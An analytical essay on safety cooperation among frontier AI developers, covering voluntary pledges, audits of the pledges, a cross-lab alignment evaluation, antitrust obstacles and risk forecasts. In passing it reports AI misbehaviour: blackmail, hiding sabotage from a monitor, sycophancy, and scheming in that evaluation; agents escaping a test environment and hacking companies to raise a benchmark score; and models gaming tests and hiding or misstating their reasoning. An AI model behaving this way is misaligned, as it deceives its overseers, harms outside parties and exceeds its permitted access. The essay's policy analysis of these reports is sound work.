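The companies also promised to set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards. That same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports and runs a fund for independent safety research.

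In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement to share information among its members. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, finds very few public details about how it works, so outsiders can't tell whether a member has broken it. Some secrecy is justified because a warning about a way around one company's safeguards could help attackers use it on another's. Members may also have more reason to trust one another than the public has to trust them. Felstead thinks companies could collaborate more deeply by working together directly than through a forum, although fear of competition law may deter them.

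### Seoul, and thresholds that each company sets

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework explaining which severe risks it would consider intolerable and how it would test for them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below its own thresholds. The frameworks were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs shortly before it.

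This is the only joint pledge that might require a company to stop. A company would break it only by crossing one of its own thresholds and carrying on. But each company chooses its thresholds, runs its own tests, and can revise both. If one company stops, its rivals don't have to, so the first to reach a dangerous level of capability would fall behind by stopping.

Felstead describes an alternative, based on Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal for "coordinated pausing", in which competing developers agree to pause if a model breaches certain safety thresholds. That would reduce the disadvantage of being more careful than competitors, but the companies didn't agree to it in Seoul.

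### Checking the White House promises

A year after the first seven companies signed, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked them what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all sixteen signatories more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

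The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13%. Scores also varied widely between promises.

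| Part of the promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Use a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for every type of risk listed | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
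| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company published its models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. Each got the point for joining a forum because it belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large government-run group, but Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether members discuss risks there. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

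The scores could be too low because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence of what they did. A company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it. The scores could also be too high. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and Wang and colleagues often gave such companies credit for the promises about marking AI-generated content. A company could earn four points out of 30 that way without doing anything.

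The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with about 40% for the others. Membership largely determined who got the point for sharing information about risks, but one point adds only 3 percentage points to a score, so this explains little of the gap. The members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write public reports, and all six were among the first seven to sign. The study can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't show what the companies would have done without any commitments.

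Wang and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to the wording of the commitments. They ask, for example, what would count as "protecting children". Meta received the point for that commitment because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough, fit each company's business, and require a public report within about six months.

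### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also reported results for its own models. All the models were already public, but the companies relaxed some external safety filters for each other so that the tests could measure how the models behaved without them.

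*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. In most of Anthropic's tests, a version of Claude played the user, invented awkward situations from 250 starting prompts and tried to draw out bad behavior. Another copy of Claude graded the conversations without being told which model it was reading. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI (2025) concentrated on whether Claude follows the right instructions, resists manipulation and admits what it doesn't know.

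| Behavior | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping users do harm | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models; o3 was about as cautious as Sonnet 4 |
| Sycophancy, or excessive agreement and praise | Anthropic | A problem for every model except o3; encouragement of apparent delusions was especially common in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 |
| Blackmail in an invented scenario | Anthropic | o3 did it in 9% of trials and o4-mini in 1%, in a version adapted for them |
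| Hiding sabotage from a monitor | Anthropic | The Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they coped better with the test software |
| Putting the operator's instructions before the user's | OpenAI | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting tricks to get round safeguards | OpenAI | The Claude models scored below o3 and o4-mini, but grading errors explain most of the gap on one benchmark |
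| Making up facts | OpenAI | The Claude models declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini declined fewer but made up more answers |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on |

Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned", but they saw worrying behavior from all of them in simulated settings. Both companies rightly avoid treating the results as a ranking. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI had developed its test of conflicting instructions by attacking its own models, which gave Claude an advantage.

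Testing another company's models also revealed faults in the tests themselves. OpenAI's automatic grader often marked a response as unsafe when a model declined tactfully instead of refusing outright, and did so more often with Claude models. A company that tests only its own models may never notice such an error. OpenAI found that most of the problems Anthropic identified in OpenAI's models were ones it was already working on.

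OpenAI found the exercise's tests straightforward to run, but Bowman and colleagues describe a "substantial logistical investment" and expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They think publishing tests for anyone to use would reach more developers.

Each company let the other publish faults in its models, but the exercise did not slow either one much, because no launch had to wait for the results. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time they appeared. Testing unreleased models would require much more trust, because each company would show its rival what it was about to sell and might have to delay a launch if the rival found something serious.

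### What the promises cost

From 2017 to 2025, developers cooperated most readily when cooperating hardly slowed them down. They endorsed principles, joined forums, published what their models could do and tested models that were already on sale. They did not agree to the Future of Life Institute's request that they all pause training more powerful models for six months.

Companies also faced obstacles other than the pressure to move quickly. Looking for insider threats or giving the government private information about risks would not delay a company's next model by much, yet Wang and colleagues found public evidence of either at only one or two companies. Such work costs money and requires openness, and the White House had arranged no monitoring or penalties. Companies may also have done some of this work without disclosing it.

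Developers have never agreed to slow down, so their record does not show that they break such agreements. Companies sign voluntary pledges only if they can accept the terms, so a record of such pledges is weak evidence of how they would behave under stricter ones. OpenAI's charter and the Seoul commitments describe circumstances in which a company should stop, but the company itself judges whether they have arisen. At the end of 2025, a developer could keep every joint pledge it had signed and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed, unless results from its own tests crossed a threshold it had set.

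## From single-company pledges to calls for a shared pace, 2026

Anthropic was the first developer to publish a policy of stopping alone if its models became too dangerous. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise, arguing that one company stopping alone might not lower the risk. By September its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down together, and his main rivals said they agreed.

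### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, quote the original public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

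Since version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has separated what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For example, the company thinks that once AI could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, a developer should have a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that point includes security research, detailed logs of its AI development and a risk report reviewed by an outsider. The company aims to promote its industry-wide recommendations, "but we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

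Its main stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research or work for the public's benefit. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Its argument depends on how much a careful company improves the behavior of the others. In the earlier example, three companies that each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe posed a total risk of about 27%. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 19%. Stopping would fail to lower the total only if it raised the risk from each of the other two to about 14.6%. That could happen if they no longer had a careful competitor to copy, or if the company that stopped had been producing safety research they all used. Anthropic doesn't estimate the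 size of this effect.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. It had expected its thresholds to be clear warning signs that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but they turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't call the risk low, but the results don't prove that the risk is high. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the strongest security measures were probably impossible for one company alone. Williams and Freund add that a company that must pause when it reaches a threshold has a reason not to notice that it has reached it.

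Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Delay until its own precautions are as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
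| A close competitor takes few precautions | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three. It describes the case in which the 2013 race model with public capabilities predicts the most danger. The promise in the second row suits a stag hunt, but a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it.

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. Their initial reaction was negative, but they conclude that admitting this was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow, and they note that it did not lower any existing safeguard. But they think a pause would have been a credible alarm, and that a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead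 will not get the same reaction. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

Many outsiders were harsher. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they consider the commitments broken, and that some now see no value in any developer's safety promises. The footnote answers the charge that Anthropic broke the letter of the policy, but not the complaint about trust, because Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firm. Rivals can't safely rely on a promise that a company can revise when it becomes hard to keep, which is a reason to want an agreement that no single company can rewrite.

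### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of its code. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents escaped and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI paused some of its training in response.

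A week later, employees of the frontier developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research and that society might need more time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

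The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also didn't specify the tools, how fast would be too fast, or who would decide, and they did not mention extinction. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 in a later count by Willison. The first-day count, from the copy of *Pacing the Frontier* saved by akrolsmir (2026), includes 267 anonymous signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz gives an early breakdown by company, with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

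| Company | Signatures | Share of staff | Senior signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive, and several other co-founders |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment |

Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, but xAI was notably absent. About 96% of staff at the three companies in the table had not signed, though many may never have been asked, since the organisers seem to have focused on senior people. The signatures are better evidence of what research leaders think than of what staff across the companies think.

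OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and its head, Sam Altman, said the company had helped with the wording. Neither endorsement required the company to change anything immediately, because the request was addressed to the government.

The people who signed the statement disagreed about whether a slowdown would be necessary or helpful. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no company would stop alone and that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether slowing would ever be necessary, but he thought it negligent to have no plan and suggested that the US and China would be enough to start with. Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international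 coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause extinction, criticised this breadth. He compared the statement's opening, that a better future "is not guaranteed", to engineers promising better commutes over a bridge that many of them expect to collapse. Mowshowitz agrees about the danger but thinks the statement needed the ambiguity to attract so many signatures. He is probably right, but the ambiguity will cause problems later. People who agree that there should be a way to slow AI development may still disagree about when to use it, and "Pacing the Frontier" does not say how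 to settle that.

### September: a resignation and a truce

OpenAI ended its pause on 28 August, 38 days after it disclosed the breach, when it began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Pachocki wrote on 6 September that racing towards AI that builds its own successors was risky, and that he favored both voluntary slowing and binding rules. In the same post, he argued that making future AI safe would require more powerful AI, which is also an argument for building it.

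Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed the stakes. Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understood them well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called for coordination between the companies and perhaps "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

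Two senior safety researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe, though he thought the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks wrote that developers continue anyway because of commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing less responsible rivals. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down", as quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

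Coxon gave up his shares by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before any would have vested. This makes a financial motive less likely, though it also means he was not there long. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared what would happen as the pressure grew. His testimony is therefore good evidence of what people inside the company believe, but it does little to show that Anthropic had already compromised safety.

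Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic also said its Responsible Scaling Policy set out when to slow development. Since February, the policy had done so only for the situations in the table above.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) quotes its central demand: "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei added that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposed three steps, each more demanding than the last. In the first, independent evaluators such as METR would work inside each company with employee-level access to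 watch how it trains and tests its models.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the call too.

Coxon's resignation reached more than 100 million people and probably hastened a change that the leaders were already moving towards. Before the resignation, Anthropic had asked for a way to pause in June, and Amodei and Pachocki had signed the July statement.

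### What the companies have agreed since

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for weeks by then and were planning an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Altman reportedly told his staff that they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead. President Trump had dismissed the safety concerns as a "hoax" and attacked the companies' efforts to slow down.

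Competition law is a more technical obstacle. Under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, a court could treat a promise to slow down as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Holland & Knight finds that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver, but Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the three companies didn't need one to work together on safety. The two positions are compatible if Lehane meant shared tests and standards, which look much less like a cartel than a common limit on how capable the next model may be.

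On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ* lists the signers and quotes the accord's promise of four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities, give an internal team the power to verify this, submit to an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process.

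AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, points out that the accord has no named auditors, deadlines or penalties, and that the signers already did most of what it asks. Trump called the accord "morally binding". AI Central also suspects that the signers want the four layers turned into law later, which the text allows, because smaller competitors would then have to pay for controls that the largest companies already have. That could happen, but it doesn't explain why the companies had been publicly asking for stricter rules than the accord's.

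The accord does not limit anyone's pace, and the private talks had not produced a limit by 22 November. That day, Pachocki published figures on OpenAI's progress in training and called for "common limits" across the industry, which developers would exceed only once they understood well enough how their models behave. Altman wrote that he hoped the field could agree to this. The proposal resembles the "coordinated pausing" that the companies left out of their Seoul commitments in 2024, but it now came from a leading developer. By publishing its figures first, OpenAI also gave rivals a little of the information that such an agreement would need.

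### Slowing down now, or only preparing to

In the last of his three Hinton Lectures in early November, Christiano set out what he thinks people should do about the risk of an AI takeover. He sits on the committee that governs safety across OpenAI, but was speaking for himself. His proposals range from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination.

Disclosure, shared standards and international agreements build on one another. Governments and rivals can't judge whether a developer is being careful unless it discloses what it is training and how it uses its models internally. With that information, developers can hold one another to the same standards, but standards that bind only American companies leave them exposed to a competitor abroad. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI described a similar order in his comment on "Pacing the Frontier", with openness at home first, then agreements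 that other countries can verify.

Christiano goes further than the July signers in arguing that developers should probably slow down now and stay at that pace until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow sharply later. He thinks the known ways of correcting AI aren't yet reliable. Training rewards high scores, so models learn to cheat for them, and when developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. He also thinks the Hugging Face breach unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for full control.

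Whether developers should slow down immediately depends on how long it takes to build a reliable system for verifying an agreement, and how soon AI automates AI research. Suppose the system needs two years and automated research is one year away. If developers signed petitions but carried on at full speed, the system would be a year late, whereas halving their pace would give them just enough time to build it. If automated research is five years away, slowing down now gains little and delays whatever good the next models would do. The forecasts therefore matter a great deal here, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed came out in the same month as the lectures.

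### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement whose signers concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They charged that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", as quoted in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They also accused it of using an image of safety to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its commitments and lobbying for self-serving rules.

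Signers included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart (economics) and Sheldon Glashow (physics), the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival company xAI. Some signers want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up, so signing indicates agreement about Anthropic's conduct, not about what any company should do instead.

Good evidence supports the first charge. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's filing for investors described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next, and presented this as a potential competitive advantage. The charge of weakening its commitments is accurate about the promise to pause, but "quietly" is unfair because Anthropic announced the change and published its reasons. It also kept the safeguards already in place. The Center alleges that Anthropic lobbied to weaken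 bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. The company's case rests on its February argument that a careful company does more good at the frontier than behind it. Max Tegmark, who signed, sees the company as driving the race it warns about. These views can both be true, because if every developer believes it is the responsible one, each has a reason to go fast, and together they produce the race they all fear.

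Six days later Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their strongest unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Two of their worries, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, were that models rewarded for passing tests learn to exploit the tests, and that the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking it. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

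Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

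The account is hard to check because the sources were anonymous, but neither company denied it in its reply. OpenAI's answer also leaves out that slower releases need not mean slower progress, since a developer can delay a release for months while the unreleased model helps to build its successor. Slower releases would also make it harder for outsiders to see how far each company had got in a race.

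### Making cooperation a duty

Some cooperation is already compulsory in the United States. California and New York require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, something Anthropic and others used to do voluntarily. Congress has not passed anything comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, all of which would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. A fourth, more drastic bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence.

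| What companies have promised or proposed | What would make it a duty |
|---|---|
| Letting independent evaluators work inside the company | The SAFE AI Act, though the evaluators would work for the government |
| Holding back a model that is too dangerous | Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which requires approval before an advanced model's release; the other two would also let the regulator block one |
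| A common limit on pace | The SAFE AI Act, which would let the government restrict how fast capabilities grow |
| Stopping altogether | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced development |

The remaining proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, has no binding federal safety standards, so it would let the government stop a model without telling developers in advance what they must achieve. Schiff's approval rule applies to releases, so by itself it would do little about a model that a company keeps for its own research.

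A legal limit on pace would solve two problems for the companies. Obeying the same law would not make them a cartel, and none of them could gain by quietly revising its own policy. But the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, after the date by which Kokotajlo's group expects AI to outperform the best human researchers. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year to act. Even a timely law would bind only companies within U.S. jurisdiction, and "Pacing the Frontier" had asked for an international effort because its signers also feared competitors outside it.

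## The arguments for and against cooperation

A developer that cooperates on safety gives something up now to reduce a danger that may never arise. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely AI is to surpass people soon, how much cooperation would reduce the danger if it does, and how much the developer has to give up. A forecast of when AI will surpass people is therefore not enough to decide the question. Even if superhuman AI were certain, cooperation would be pointless if it didn't reduce the danger, and a 5% chance could be enough to justify cooperation that required giving up almost nothing.

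### From a forecast to a policy

In May and June 2026, LEAP's panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. A catastrophe was defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Slow progress means that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while rapid progress means that it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates.

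| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 |

If *p* is the chance of rapid progress by 2030 and *g* is the share of the gap that cooperation would close, then cooperation takes *p* × *g* × 8 percentage points off the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The next table shows this reduction for a low, a middle and a high chance of rapid progress, counting anything short of rapid progress as slow.

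| Chance of rapid progress (*p*) | Risk by 2100 without further cooperation | Fall if cooperation closes a tenth of the gap | Fall if it closes half | Fall if it closes all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 0.04 points | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 4.0% | 0.2 points | 1 point | 2 points |
| 60% | 6.8% | 0.48 points | 2.4 points | 4.8 points |

The low chance roughly fits LEAP's AGI dates. The high one is near the top of the range that Kokotajlo's group gave in November for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, although LEAP's rapid scenario also includes physical tasks. (LEAP's own 23% for rapid progress is a forecast of how panelists will vote, so it isn't a value for *p*.)

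A catastrophe of this size would kill at least 800 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Lowering its probability by even 0.04 percentage points would therefore save at least 320,000 lives on average, and lowering it by 0.2 points would save at least 1.6 million. The benefit is 12 times as large at the highest chance of rapid progress as at the lowest, and 10 times as large if cooperation closes the whole gap as if it closes a tenth of it. So how well cooperation works matters about as much as when AI surpasses people, but there are far fewer forecasts of it.

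The 8-point gap is a difference between two conditional forecasts, so it doesn't measure the effect of slowing AI down. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, forecasters might think a bad economy in 2027 more likely if the Democrats win in 2026, but only because an economy that is already bad would help the Democrats win. Similarly, progress may turn out slow because superhuman AI is very hard to build, in which case a reckless company couldn't build it either. An agreement to slow down wouldn't make AI any harder to build. Developers would still have the chips and most of the knowledge needed to speed up whenever they chose, so the risk would probably stay above 2%.

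Some of the gap is probably causal. Both optimistic and pessimistic panelists wrote that fast progress raises the risk by leaving less time for policy and society to adapt, and a limit on pace would restore some of that time. Cooperation could also lower the risk without slowing progress, for example if one company's tests caught a fault that another had missed. But past agreements required little of anyone, so it is safer to assume that cooperation would close a tenth of the gap than half of it.

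### Six objections

Critics of cooperation raise at least six objections, and most of them are stronger against an agreed limit on the pace of AI development than against companies testing each other's models.

| Objection | Testing each other's models | An agreed limit on pace |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks competition law | Unlikely | Quite possible, unless a law requires it |
| It protects the biggest companies | Only if the tests become a condition for selling AI | Yes, in some forms |
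| Rivals will cheat | They have little to gain | The main difficulty |
| It delays the benefits of AI | By weeks, or not at all | By as long as the limit holds AI back |
| It fixes the wrong tests | Yes, if everyone adopts the same ones | Yes, if a test triggers the limit |
| The market already rewards safety | True of faults that customers notice | Hardly, since customers want better models sooner |

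### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output without considering any justification. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) expects that most joint safety work would survive a challenge, but fears that legal uncertainty deters companies from trying. In his longer paper, he considers testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and jointly building models for safety tests unlikely to cause serious trouble, as long as the companies don't exchange prices or release dates.

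A coordinated pause is harder to defend because it restricts output. Felstead compares four versions, which Alaga and Schuett had described in 2023.

| Version | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when a model fails certain tests | Considerable; a court might condemn it automatically |
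| Shared auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, and pauses if the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Unclear; an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

OpenAI's charter could cause a similar problem. A company may decide on its own to stop competing, but OpenAI also promises to help the rival, which would presumably have to agree. Felstead thinks a court might see the arrangement as an illegal agreement to restrict output.

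A safety motive may not do much to protect cooperating developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to bid against one another on price. The engineers had argued that cheap work would be dangerous. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this precedent arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against harm to competition. A company would then have to defend a pause as good for competition, even though the pause would be an agreement not to compete on speed.

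Felstead proposes four remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees joint research the rule of reason and lets partners limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. The act excludes restrictions on output. He would admit pauses that respond to a specific danger, under a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review.
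- Congress could exempt the exchange of information about AI dangers, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. They opened an inquiry in February 2026 and took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026), but had issued nothing by July.
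- Companies could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond.

Officials seem more willing to advise AI developers on antitrust law than to exempt them from it. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed an exemption and favored guidance.

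Guidance can't prevent private lawsuits, however. By 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers still have to prove that there was an agreement, and four executives saying they favor the same thing is not obviously one. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage such statements, which rivals need to trust one another.

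Competition law is therefore a weak objection to shared testing, but it is a good reason for governments rather than companies to set any limit on the pace of development. Amodei's proposal allows for this, since it mentions government mediation as an alternative to a waiver.

### Who writes the rules

Ferguson's "moat" refers to the worry that large AI companies will use safety rules to keep smaller ones out. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company helping to set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. One of the Chamber's experts said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies have raised the same concern about Amodei's waiver.

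Caution can be hard to tell from self-interest, even in a good cause. Anthropic runs a consortium, Project Glasswing, whose members use the company's Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. When the project began, members had exclusive access to the model, which was far more capable than any on public sale. Keeping such a model from criminals is sensible, but the restriction also gave members an advantage over everyone else.

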